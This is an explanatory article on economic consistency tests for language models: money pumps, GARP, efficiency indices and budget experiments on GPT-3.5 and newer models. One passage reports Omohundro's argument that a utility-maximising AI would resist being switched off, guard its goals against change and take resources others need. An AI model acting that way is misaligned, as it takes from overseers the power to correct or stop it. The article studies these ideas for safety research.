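# Testing whether language models choose consistently and whether they can be exploited

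## What the tests look for and why AI safety researchers care

Economists consider a person's choices consistent if one fixed ranking of the options could explain them all. Since 2023, researchers have applied tests of this kind to large language models. They are interested partly because people now let these models buy things and make plans for them, and partly because of an older argument in AI safety. According to that argument, agents with inconsistent preferences lose money or other things they value, so capable AI systems will come to choose consistently.

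The simplest case of such a loss involves three items. An agent owns item A. It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it will pay $1 to swap any item for one it prefers. A trader offers it C in return for A and $1, and the agent accepts. The agent then pays another $1 to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A. It now holds A again and has $3 less, and its preferences allow the trader to start another round. Philosophers and economists call this series of trades a money pump. The agent's exploitability is the amount that another party could reliably extract from it by using only the inconsistencies in its choices, which is $3 per round in this example.

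Preferences can form a cycle even when each one seems reasonable on its own. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) illustrates this with an example from a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. A candidate has three job offers: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate might choose the higher title when the pay gap is $500, but the higher salary when the gap is $1,000. A corrupt dean can then charge $20 for each of three changes of contract, collecting $60 and leaving the candidate with the original offer. The name "money pump" dates from 1965.

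The money pump assumes that the agent cares about money and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* notes, that it would always give up some sum for the next swap, however much it has already paid. A trader can't take money from an agent that never pays for anything, but the agent may still waste time cycling through the same options.

### Preferences, choices and utility

The trader in this story sees the agent give up A and a dollar for C, and concludes that it prefers C to A. This is a revealed preference, meaning one inferred from what an agent chose over other available options, whatever it says about itself. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of choice on such observations, without referring to mental states. But the inference can be wrong. Dean (2015), in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, gives the example of a customer who picks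 a bottle in a large wine shop without looking at most of the shelves, and so probably doesn't pick their favourite. Dean therefore treats revealed preference as a consequence of a model in which people pick the best option by their own ranking, and the aim is to test whether their choices fit that model.

The agent with the three items lacks transitivity, which requires that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. It does have completeness, which requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Completeness can also fail, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. This person is not indifferent. If they were, a small bonus on one side would decide the matter, but adding a dollar to the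 pandas' side would probably settle nothing. Experiments can easily miss this difference, because a forced-choice question, which allows only the listed options as answers, produces a pick whether or not the agent has a ranking.

A utility function gives each option a number, such that the chooser always takes the available option with the highest number. For the agent in the money pump no such numbers exist. They would have to satisfy

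u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A),

which makes u(A) larger than itself. With a finite list of options, Dean's notes state, a utility function exists exactly when the preferences are both complete and transitive. The numbers carry little meaning beyond their order: 3, 2 and 1 describe the same chooser as 300, 2 and 1. For purchases at varying prices, economists use a related condition, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), to decide whether any well-behaved utility function could explain what someone bought.

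### The coherence argument

An early source for the claim that AI systems will grow out of such cycles is *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He predicted that self-improving systems would express their goals as utility functions and try to act as rational economic agents. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) on the paper explains why. He says a system is exploited when it loses resources "with no compensating benefit, according to its own values". Markets and natural selection create pressure against habits that lead to such losses, but only those that a competitor is currently exploiting. Omohundro expected that a machine able to examine and rewrite its own code would look for every weakness a rival might one day use, and remove those it could fix without using too many resources. At the limit, it would behave as if it maximised expected utility, which means choosing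 the action with the highest average utility across its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a longer version of the argument, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Its central idea is the dominated strategy, a course of action that leaves the agent worse off, by its own preferences, than another open to it. Paying $3 to end up with A is dominated by keeping A. The argument does not favour any particular order of preference among the three items, since any consistent order would have prevented the loss. Yudkowsky holds that a large family of mathematical results has the same form, with each kind of inconsistency corresponding to some way of needlessly giving up things the agent wants. On this view, an agent that is never seen doing so will look to an observer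 as if it has probabilities and a utility function and maximises expected utility.

Yudkowsky's example for gambles adapts a famous experiment, the Allais paradox. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but they also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has zero utility, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m), and doubling both sides gives the opposite of the first. He then shows how someone could take money from a person with these preferences. A coin toss decides whether the player gets nothing or goes on to play for a prize, and a switch sets that prize to either the certain $1 million or the 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts at the certain million. Before the toss, the player is choosing between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance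 of $5 million, so the player pays a penny to move the switch to the gamble. If the player wins the toss, the choice is then between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so the player pays another penny to move the switch back.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that a trader can impose a guaranteed loss on any agent that violates the axioms of expected utility theory, such as completeness and transitivity. The second is that sufficiently sophisticated AI systems will avoid such losses, because people will work hard to make them competent and exploitable behaviour is incompetent. If both hold, these systems will act as if they maximised expected utility, though they need not explicitly calculate it. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who saves as many lives as the budget allows and finds it distasteful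 to put a price on any of them. An observer could still work out a price per life, say $500,000, from what the administrator funded and refused, even if the administrator had never thought of one.

Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* gives the clearest statement of what we should observe if the argument is right. Its example is an agent that spends $50 on each leg of a taxi ride from Berkeley to San Francisco to San Jose and back to Berkeley. The agent may stop because it notices that it has lost $150, because its programmers notice, or because a training process that rewards good results removes the habit without anyone having identified it as irrational. The article argues that if people can foresee a particular inconsistency in an advanced agent, the agent has the computing power to find it too, and that an inconsistency large enough for people to care about is harmful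 enough to be worth removing. This prediction holds only if the optimization pressure is strong and general and the fix takes few resources, and an inconsistency that does the agent no harm may survive.

If this argument is right, language models should show less exploitable inconsistency as they become more capable. Harmless inconsistency need not shrink at the same rate, or at all, so measuring the losses caused by inconsistency tests the argument more directly than counting contradictions.

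The question matters to safety researchers because Omohundro argued that a system that maximises a utility function will behave in certain predictable ways. For example, a robot whose only goal is to win at chess will protect its utility function from change, resist being switched off because it could then win no more games, and acquire resources even if others need them. If capable systems do tend towards utility maximisation, researchers can predict some of the behaviour of machines that nobody has built yet.

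### How a language model produces a choice

All of this assumes an agent that has preferences and acts on them. A language model produces text, and how it does so affects what a test can find. The model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it draws one according to those probabilities. Given a choice between A and B, a model might assign a probability of 0.6 to "A" and 0.4 to "B". An experimenter who asks the question a hundred times will then see A about sixty times.

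If a model sometimes picks A over B and sometimes B over A, it is not obvious which it prefers. The natural answer is the one it picks more often, but then a single reply is weak evidence, and inconsistency can appear by chance. Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C and A over C with a probability of 0.7 each. Those leanings fit the ranking A, B, C. Yet if the experimenter asks each question once, the three answers form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The model would therefore look intransitive in about one trial in five.

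Experimenters can raise or lower this randomness with a setting called temperature. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At T = 1, the model's probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 stay the same. At T = 0.5 they become about 0.69 and 0.31, and at T = 2 about 0.55 and 0.45. At T = 0 the software takes the most probable token, so the model picks A practically every time, and it would do the same if the original probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49. The cycles in the previous example would also vanish. The temperature an experimenter chooses therefore affects how decided a model seems and, to some extent, how consistent it seems.

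Consistency tests are also harder to interpret because a model starts each session, meaning each conversation, with no memory of earlier ones, unless the product copies notes from earlier chats into new ones. If a researcher asks about A and B in one session, B and C in another, and C and A in a third, the answers may form a cycle, but it is debatable whether a pattern across separate runs of the same program counts as one agent contradicting itself. Asking all three questions in one session avoids this problem, but the earlier answers then become part of the text from which the model computes its next one, so it may stay consistent with them when it would not have been consistent otherwise. A money pump also requires a balance that carries over from trade to trade, and across separate sessions only the experimenter's records provide one.

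Many recent models also have a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate thinking before it answers. The software samples that thinking token by token too, so the model can weigh different considerations in two runs and make different choices. By the end of a run, the preceding reasoning may have made the choice almost certain. In that case, the final probabilities of "A" and "B" from one run are a poor guide to how often the model would choose each, and the experimenter has to repeat the whole run many times. The same model may also choose differently with reasoning switched on than with it off, and researchers have no agreed rule for which set of choices to call its preferences.

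We can still speak of a language model's preferences if we follow Bales, who treats a preference as a disposition to choose and makes no claim about mental states. Under this definition, a model's preferences are regularities in its choices under stated conditions, including the temperature, how the test is divided into sessions, and the reasoning mode.

### The kinds of test

Researchers have mostly borrowed their methods from experiments on people. In a budget task, the model repeatedly divides a sum of money between goods as their prices change, and the researcher checks whether any utility function could explain the purchases. In pairwise tests, the model chooses between two options at a time, often for hundreds of pairs, and the researcher looks for cycles or estimates a utility for every option. Researchers also reword a problem without changing its options or payoffs and count how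 often the model's answer changes. In betting tests, the model states probabilities and the researcher looks for a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that are each fair by those probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. In trading tests, which are the closest to the three-item case, the researcher offers the model a series of exchanges and records what it has left at the end.

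## How budget choices are scored

A budget task often has 25 rounds or more, each with new prices. From the prices and purchases, the researcher works out which options the agent preferred to others and whether those preferences conflict.

### What a purchase reveals

Suppose an agent spends $10 on one bundle of goods when another bundle would have cost $8. It could have had the cheaper bundle and didn't take it, so it has directly revealed a preference for the one it bought. In symbols, let pₜ be the list of prices in round t and xₜ the list of quantities bought, so that pₜ · xₜ (each price times its quantity, added up) is what the agent spent. The agent directly reveals a preference for xₜ over another bundle xₛ if

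pₜ · xₛ ≤ pₜ · xₜ.

If xₛ would have cost strictly less, the preference is strict, because the agent could have bought xₛ plus a little more of everything, and it presumably prefers more to less. Without an assumption like this, any set of purchases would pass the test. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that an agent indifferent between all bundles could have made any purchases.

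Choices can also reveal preferences indirectly. If the agent reveals a preference for x₁ over x₂ in one round and for x₂ over x₃ in another, by transitivity it prefers x₁ to x₃, even if it never had the chance to choose between them.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that these preferences not contradict each other. If the agent has revealed a preference for x over y, directly or through a chain of choices, it must not buy y when x would have cost strictly less.

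Here is a violation. There are two goods. At prices of $1 and $2, the agent buys 2 units of the first good and 4 of the second, or (2, 4) for short. At prices of $2 and $1, it buys (4, 2). Each purchase costs $10:

1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10 and 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 10.

In each round, the bundle from the other round would have cost $8:

1 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 8 and 2 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 8.

So the agent has revealed a strict preference for (2, 4) over (4, 2) and for (4, 2) over (2, 4). No utility function can assign each bundle a higher value than the other. The agent went wrong by buying more of whichever good was more expensive.

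With only two goods, every violation of GARP includes a contradiction between just two purchases, as in this example. Longer cycles without such a pair can occur only with three or more goods, so a two-good task is a limited test of transitivity.

GARP can also be too strict when goods come only in whole units. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example in which someone buys one unit of the first good when the prices are $3 and $2, and one unit of the second when the prices are $2 and $3. This violates GARP, but a person who just wants as many items as possible could make both choices, because buying the cheaper good would have left only $1, which is not enough for another item. The problem disappears if the person can spend that dollar on another good that comes in any quantity.

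### Why Afriat's theorem runs both ways

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function explains all of them. A well-behaved function rises when the agent gets more and has no sudden jumps. It explains a purchase if nothing else the agent could have afforded in that round has higher utility.

An agent with such a function must satisfy GARP. A bundle that is revealed preferred to another has at least as much utility, and strictly more if the preference is strict. A cycle containing a strict preference would therefore give some bundle more utility than itself.

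The other direction is more surprising, since the purchases might have come from an agent with no utility function at all. The proof builds one. It gives each round a utility level uₜ, for the bundle bought, and a positive number λₜ, for what an extra dollar was worth in that round. The numbers have to satisfy

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ (pₜ · xₛ − pₜ · xₜ)

for every pair of rounds. Each round then puts a ceiling on the utility of any bundle. The ceiling is uₜ for a bundle that would have cost what the agent spent, higher for a dearer bundle and lower for a cheaper one. The utility of a bundle is the lowest of its ceilings. Nothing affordable in round t can have a utility above uₜ, and the inequalities ensure that the bundle the agent bought has exactly uₜ. GARP is what makes it possible to find the numbers. The proof starts with the most preferred purchases and works down, which it could not do if the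 ranking went round in a circle.

For example, suppose an agent with $10 buys (5, 2.5) at prices of $1 and $2, and (2.5, 5) at prices of $2 and $1. Each bundle would have cost $12.50 in the other round, so neither purchase reveals anything about the other bundle, and GARP holds. We can set both utility levels to 0 and both values of λ to 1. For a bundle (a, b), this gives

U(a, b) = the smaller of a + 2b − 10 and 2a + b − 10.

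Both purchases have a utility of 0, and the agent could not have afforded anything with a higher utility in either round. But the function a × b explains the purchases equally well, so the theorem doesn't show which function, if any, the agent uses.

The economist Andrews (2026) observes in *Revealed Rationality* that if a model's purchases satisfy GARP, no further test of the same purchases can show that they conflict with utility maximisation. This is one reason Andrews proposes using such tests in training as well as evaluation.

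### The critical cost efficiency index

GARP is pass or fail, and an agent that makes one small slip in 25 rounds fails just as a chaotic one does. The most common way to grade the failures is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which Afriat introduced in 1973. The idea is to count a preference as revealed only if the rejected bundle was cheaper by some margin. For a number e between 0 and 1, the purchase of xₜ now reveals a preference over xₛ only if

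pₜ · xₛ ≤ e × (pₜ · xₜ).

Lowering e removes revealed preferences and eventually all the contradictions among them. The CCEI is the highest e at which GARP holds (or, strictly, the upper limit of such values).

In the worked violation, the agent spent $10 each time, and the other bundle would have cost $8. With e = 0.9, we compare $8 with $9, so both preferences are still strict and the agent still fails. With e = 0.8, we compare $8 with $8, so the preferences are no longer strict and there is no contradiction. The CCEI is therefore 0.8.

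*On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) argues against the common description of a score of 0.8 as the agent wasting 20% of its income. Waste means that the agent could have reached the same goal for less, and if no utility function fits the choices, it is unclear what the goal was. Even if the goal was to get the same bundles, the share wasted can differ from 20%. In the paper's example, a consumer spends $1 in each of two rounds. The second round's bundle would have cost $0.50 in the first round, and the first round's bundle would have cost $0.80 in the second. The CCEI is 0.8, because at any e below 0.8 the second purchase no longer reveals a preference over the first, and the cycle breaks. But if the consumer had bought each bundle in the other round, both would have cost $1.30 in total instead of $2, a saving of 35%.

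Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend the index by stating its meaning more carefully. If the CCEI is 0.8, there is a utility function under which the agent could not have saved more than about 20% of its budget in any round while reaching the same utility it got in that round. Under any well-behaved utility function, it could have saved about 20% in at least one round. Echenique accepts this reading and recommends that researchers use it. However, it describes only the worst round under the most favourable utility function, which is a much weaker claim than most readers would take from "wasted 20%".

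### The money pump index

The 35% in Echenique's example is the basis of another index, which he, Lee and Shum had proposed ten years earlier in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*. They imagine a trader who buys each bundle when it is cheap and sells it to the consumer when it is expensive.

In the worked violation, the trader starts with (2, 4). In the first round it sells this to the agent for $10 and buys (4, 2) on the market for $8. In the second round it sells (4, 2) to the agent for $10 and buys (2, 4) for $8. The trader again holds (2, 4) and has gained $4. The money pump index is this gain as a share of what the agent spent, so it is 4/20 = 0.2. For a cycle of purchases x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, after which the trader returns to x₁, the general formula is

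The money pump index measures how much money a trader could extract from a model whose budget choices form a cycle. In such a cycle, the model buys bundle x₁ at prices p₁ when it could have afforded x₂, buys x₂ at prices p₂ when it could have afforded x₃, and so on, until it buys xₙ at prices pₙ when it could have afforded x₁. The index is the amount the trader could extract divided by the model's total spending in the cycle: [p₁ · (x₁ − x₂) + p₂ · (x₂ − x₃) + … + pₙ · (xₙ − x₁)] / [p₁ · x₁ + p₂ · x₂ + … + pₙ · xₙ].

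The worked violation scores 0.2 on the money pump index and 0.8 on the CCEI. These add up to 1 only because both rounds have the same gap. Echenique's consumer also has a CCEI of 0.8, but a money pump index of 0.35, because the money pump index adds up the gaps in every round while the CCEI depends on the gap that is easiest to close.

This index is closer than the CCEI to measuring exploitability in the coherence argument's sense, but nobody has taken money from the agent. The researcher calculates what a trader could have gained from the agent's past purchases, and Echenique and colleagues stress that "the devious arbitrager is a fictional character". An agent that noticed a real trader might buy differently.

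In two years of supermarket purchases by 494 American households, 396 households violated GARP, but the typical index was only about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 a month. Violations of that size could have come from errors in the recorded prices. A model with an index of a few per cent is therefore about as consistent as an ordinary household.

A long list of purchases usually contains many cycles, each with its own index. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example in which three purchases form three cycles, with indices of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.2. Echenique and colleagues used the mean or median index across cycles, but 26 purchases have about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles to check. In a comment on their paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues proved that calculating either average is computationally hard, which makes both impractical for large datasets. Kader's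 method estimates them from random samples of cycles. On the supermarket data it took seconds, and the results were close to those from short cycles alone.

The average gain can also rise when a consumer's choices become more consistent. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, describe a consumer with four cycles, from which a trader could gain $2, $1, $2 and $1. A slight change to one purchase removes the two $1 cycles, which raises the average gain from $1.50 to about $2. Lanier et al. prefer to measure the most that a trader could gain in total, which is also easy to compute.

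### Counting the rounds that fit

Neither index shows whether an agent is inconsistent all the time or only once. Echenique describes two consumers, Alice and Bob, who each have two incompatible sets of tastes. Under one set they spend 90% of the budget on the first good, and under the other they spend 90% on the second. Bob switches between the sets every round, while Alice switches only once, in the last of ten rounds. At the prices in the example, both have a CCEI of 0.8.

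The Houtman-Maks index distinguishes Alice from Bob. It is the largest share of purchases that together satisfy GARP. Alice scores 0.9, because dropping the tenth round leaves nine that satisfy it. Bob scores 0.5, because every purchase made with one set of tastes contradicts every purchase made with the other. The index has the opposite weakness to the money pump index, because it counts rounds but ignores how much money was at stake in them.

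Finding the largest consistent set is computationally hard in general but manageable for most experiments. In *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index*, He and Hu (2026) report that the best earlier method solved several classic datasets within a second, and they give an exact method that can handle much larger ones.

### When a perfect CCEI hides a violation

An agent can violate GARP and still have a CCEI of 1. In the worked violation, suppose the agent had instead bought 3⅓ units of each good in the second round, when prices were $2 and $1. This bundle costs $10 at either round's prices. The agent spent $10 on (2, 4) in the first round, so it revealed a preference for (2, 4), though not a strict one. In the second round (2, 4) would have cost only $8, so the agent revealed a strict preference for the new bundle. This violates GARP, and a trader could gain $2 from the $20 spent, a money pump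 index of 0.1. But any e below 1 removes the first preference and breaks the cycle, so the CCEI is 1. Echenique and colleagues construct a case with three purchases in which the CCEI is 1 and the money pump index can be made arbitrarily close to 1.

Andrews proves that such cases almost never arise if the experimenter chooses prices in the right way. There are four conditions:

- The experimenter draws each round's prices independently, from a continuous range.
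- The budget is fixed, or drawn independently of the prices.
- The agent spends the whole budget.
- Its choice in each round depends only on that round's prices and budget.

Under these conditions, with probability one, the CCEI is 1 exactly when GARP holds. A GARP violation can leave the CCEI at 1 only if there is a tie, meaning that some bundle from one round would have cost exactly the budget in another. For any given bundle, the prices that produce a tie lie on a line (or, with more goods, a plane or hyperplane), and prices drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of landing exactly on it. Without ties, every preference in a cycle is strict, so the cycle remains when e is lowered slightly, and the CCEI is below 1.

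A test of a language model can easily break these conditions. If the prices are whole numbers, or have only two decimal places, ties are possible. And if all the rounds run in one session, earlier purchases remain in the model's context, so its choices may depend on earlier prices too. In either case the experimenter can check GARP directly, which is quick.

The money pump index does not have this blind spot, but a small change in the agent's choices can make it jump. If the agent in this example had bought slightly less of the first good and more of the second, its bundle would have cost a little over $10 in the first round. The agent would then have satisfied GARP, and its index would have dropped from 0.1 to 0. Andrews considers these jumps a possible drawback for training, where a smoother measure is easier to use.

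### Could a random agent pass?

A good score means little if almost any agent would get one, and two budgets are a very weak test. Suppose an agent faces the prices in the worked violation and spends its whole $10 in each round by picking a random point on the budget line. Its first-round bundle would also have been affordable in the second round one time in three, and its second-round bundle would have been affordable in the first round equally often. A violation requires both, which happens one time in nine, so this agent passes 89% of the time.

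The economist Stephen Bronars proposed this random chooser as a benchmark in 1987. A test's power is the share of simulated random choosers that violate GARP on the budgets used in the experiment. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, used 25 budgets with random prices, and 99.9% of their simulated choosers violated GARP. Random choice therefore cannot explain their language model's scores.

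Adding a budget helps reveal inconsistent choices only if its line crosses another budget line. If prices stay the same and only the budget grows, the agent can never contradict itself, because it could not have afforded the later bundles on the earlier budgets.

A test with high power against a random agent may also have low power against other kinds of inconsistency. Echenique gives the example of a consumer who spends 98% of the budget on the second good in round one and 98% on the third good in round two. In one experiment, the third good is cheap in round one and the second good is cheap in round two, so the consumer buys an expensive good both times and has a CCEI of about 0.2. In the other experiment, the first good is cheap in round two, and the same consumer commits no violations. Random agents do equally well in both experiments because the experiments differ only in which good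 has which price.

### Passing by habit

The agent that bought (5, 2.5) and (2.5, 5) followed the rule of spending half its budget on each good. This rule satisfies GARP at any prices and with any budgets because, for a given total cost, a × b is largest when the agent spends the same amount on both goods. Economists call a × b a Cobb-Douglas utility function. The agent gets a CCEI of 1, a Houtman-Maks index of 1 and a money pump index of 0, but it can follow the rule without knowing what the goods are or whether it wants them.

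Language models may well have such habits. Chen and colleagues note that "50-50 split" is a common phrase in text about dividing things, and suggest that a model may fall back on an even split when prices are in an unfamiliar format. They also checked that their model's choices weren't merely clustered in one place, by testing whether it bought relatively less of a good as its relative price rose. But the half-and-half rule also scores perfectly on that check, since under it doubling a good's price halves the quantity bought.

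This makes it harder to treat a high score as a sign of capability, or as evidence that the model has stable preferences about the goods in question. It doesn't undermine the coherence argument itself, which predicts only that capable agents will behave as if they maximised utility, however they do it. A more informative experiment would use goods for which an even split makes no sense, such as a useful item and a useless one.

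### A pump that GARP allows

An agent can satisfy GARP and still lose money to a trader. Suppose there is only one good, and the agent buys 1 unit when the price is $1 and 2 units when the price is $2. At the $1 price, 2 units would have cost $2 and the agent spent only $1, so its choice revealed no preference for 1 unit over 2, and GARP holds.

A trader who starts with 1 unit can sell it to the agent for $1 in the first round and buy 2 units for $2, a net outlay of $1. In the second round, the trader sells those 2 units to the agent for $4 and buys 1 back for $2, a net gain of $2. The trader ends with 1 unit again and an extra $1. The agent spent $5 on 3 units, but could have bought them for $4 by buying 2 in the first round and 1 in the second.

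Lanier and colleagues explain that this is consistent with Afriat's theorem because GARP rules out only the pumps in which the trader doesn't lose money in any round. Ruling out all pumps requires a stronger condition called cyclical monotonicity, under which the numerator of the money pump formula is not positive for any cycle, whether or not the bundles were affordable. This condition holds exactly when the agent has a quasilinear utility function. Such an agent maximises the value of the goods minus what it pays for them, so a dollar is worth the same to it in every round.

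No function of this kind fits the agent's purchases in the example. If v(1) and v(2) are the values it places on 1 and 2 units, its first purchase requires v(1) − 1 ≥ v(2) − 2, so the second unit is worth at most $1. Its second purchase requires v(2) − 4 ≥ v(1) − 2, so the second unit is worth at least $2.

That need not be a mistake. Polisson and Quah, as well as Lanier and colleagues, suggest that the second round might be a holiday, when people buy more festive food even though it costs more. In a budget task, the agent may not have had a choice. If the experimenter gives it $1 in the first round and $4 in the second, and it has to spend everything on the one good, it can only buy 1 unit and then 2. The trader's $1 then comes entirely from the experimenter's budgets. Cyclical monotonicity is a fair test of an agent only if the agent can decide how much to spend in each round and save the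 rest for later.

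## Budget experiments on language models

In 2023, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, on the kind of budget task that economists give to people. OpenAI has since replaced the model, but later experiments copied the design.

The researchers told the model to act as a human decision maker and to pick the solutions it liked most. In each of 25 rounds it had 100 points to divide between two goods at randomly drawn prices. There were four versions of the task, which the researchers call domains:

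- **Risk:** two assets, only one of which would pay out, with equal chances.
- **Time:** a payment today and a payment in a month.
- **Social:** a payment to the decision maker and a payment to a stranger.
- **Food:** meat and tomatoes.

The model went through each domain 100 times at a temperature of 0, for a total of 10,000 rounds. Beforehand, the researchers asked it three questions about the rules, 25 times each, and it always answered correctly. They also recruited 347 people from a representative US sample. Some did the task in the same format as the model, and the others did it in one of two altered formats.

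### GPT-3.5 beside people

GPT-3.5 was more consistent than the people. It had no GARP violations in 95 of its 100 runs in the risk domain, 89 in time, 81 in social and 92 in food. Its mean CCEI ranged from 0.997 to 0.999 across domains, while the people's ranged from 0.963 to 0.985. Earlier studies of people had found an average of 0.918. The model was also more consistent than the people on the money pump and Houtman-Maks indices.

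The model also responded to prices more reliably than the people did. The correlation between a good's relative price and the relative quantity bought, where −1 is a perfect response, averaged between −0.951 and −0.992 for the model and between −0.673 and −0.826 for the people. Raising the temperature to 0.5 or 1 hardly affected the model's consistency but made more of its answers unusable (4.7% and 9.8%, respectively).

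These are impressive scores, but the purchases themselves suggest that the model may have had an easy way of getting them. Chen and colleagues estimated which utility function best explained the choices. For a bundle (a, b), their formula amounts to

U(a, b) = α × a^ρ + (1 − α) × b^ρ.

The weight α measures how much the buyer cares about one good relative to the other (in the risk domain, the larger payout relative to the smaller), and ρ measures how readily the buyer swaps one good for the other when prices change. The estimates for people varied a lot between domains. For example, people put a weight of 0.735 on their own payment in the social domain, but only 0.513 on the payment today in the time domain. The model's α was between 0.501 and 0.512 in every domain and its ρ was between 0.466 and 0.520, so it traded off meat against tomatoes in nearly the same way as its own payment against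 a stranger's.

If α and ρ are both exactly one half, the buyer maximises √a + √b by dividing the points in proportion to how much of each good one point buys. Suppose one point buys 3 units of A or 1 unit of B. The best split is 75 points on A and 25 on B, which gives √225 + √25 = 20. An even split gives √150 + √50, or about 19.3. So a model that simply split its points in the ratio of the two numbers in the prompt would never violate GARP, and would produce estimates of α and ρ very close to one half, whatever the goods were. This doesn't prove that GPT-3.5 used such a shortcut, but it makes the scores weak evidence that the model had preferences about money or food.

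### The same budgets in another format

The original prompts stated prices in the form "1 point = X units". In one variation, Chen and colleagues turned this around to "Y points = 1 unit", which left every budget the same. In the other, the model chose from a list of 11 possible purchases instead of naming its own split. Both changes made GPT-3.5 much less consistent.

| Domain | People, original format | GPT-3.5, original format | GPT-3.5, points per unit | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
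|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

*Mean CCEI in the experiments by Chen and colleagues.*

Scores varied widely around the averages. With restated prices, 34% of runs in the risk domain and 88% in the social domain had a CCEI below 0.9. The changes also lowered people's scores, but by less.

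Chen and colleagues suspect that the restated prices made the model fall back on a common phrase, the equal split. They suggest that the list of options made it fall back on another, "all or nothing", and the model did spend everything on one good more often in that format. They left both explanations for later studies to test.

An equal split can't fully explain a low score, because a model that always divided its points equally between the two goods would have a CCEI of 1. So would a model that always bought equal quantities of the two goods. To get a low score, a model has to switch between rules. Suppose it has 100 points to spend in each round. In one round the goods cost 1 and 9 points, and the model buys 10 units of each. In another they cost 3 and 6 points, and it spends 50 points on each, which buys 16⅔ units of the first good and 8⅓ of the second. The second bundle would have cost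 about 92 points in the first round, and the first bundle would have cost 90 in the second. The two purchases contradict each other because each time the model chose one bundle when it could have bought the other for less. The CCEI is about 0.92.

In three of the domains, GPT-3.5's response to the restated prices seems to mix equal spending with equal quantities. The correlation between relative price and relative quantity would be −1 for equal spending and about 0 for equal quantities, and the model's averages were −0.50 for food, −0.12 for time and −0.05 for risk. In the social domain the correlation was 0.27, so the model tended to buy relatively more of a good when it was relatively more expensive. Buying this way is the surest way to violate GARP, and it fits the very low score of 0.698.

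Two of the same researchers later took part in a rerun of the risk and social tasks on newer models. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They presented the 25 rounds one at a time and kept the earlier rounds and answers in the conversation. In one variation they put all 25 rounds into a single prompt, and in another they offered a list of 21 options in steps of 5 points.

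| Model | Domain | One round at a time | All 25 in one prompt | 21 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Risk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | Social | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Social | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Risk | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Social | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Risk | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
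| Qwen2.5 7B | Social | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

*Mean CCEI over 100 runs in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.*

The two large models did almost perfectly in every format, while the two small ones did much worse when the format changed. Wang and colleagues conclude that progress between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o removed the harm done by listing options, and that the problem persists in smaller models. This roughly fits the coherence argument, since the more capable models were also more consistent. But the experiment covered only four models, each from a different developer, so it can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

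The comparison with GPT-3.5 is also imperfect because the newer models chose from a longer list. A short list can make even a consistent buyer look slightly inconsistent, since its preferred split may be missing. And the three variations that Wang and colleagues focus on do not include the restated prices, which produced GPT-3.5's lowest score.

The closest evidence on that point comes from *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (Kim, Kovach and colleagues, 2024). Kim and colleagues say that Chen and colleagues adapted the risk task, which came from an earlier experiment on people, because early GPT models failed to stay within the budget. In the 2026 version of their paper, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5 the original task, with a price for each asset, and it stayed within the budget. However, they asked GPT-5 to recommend purchases to a customer and scored how well it learned the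 customer's preferences from past choices. They did not test GPT-5's own choices for GARP violations.

### Giving the model a role

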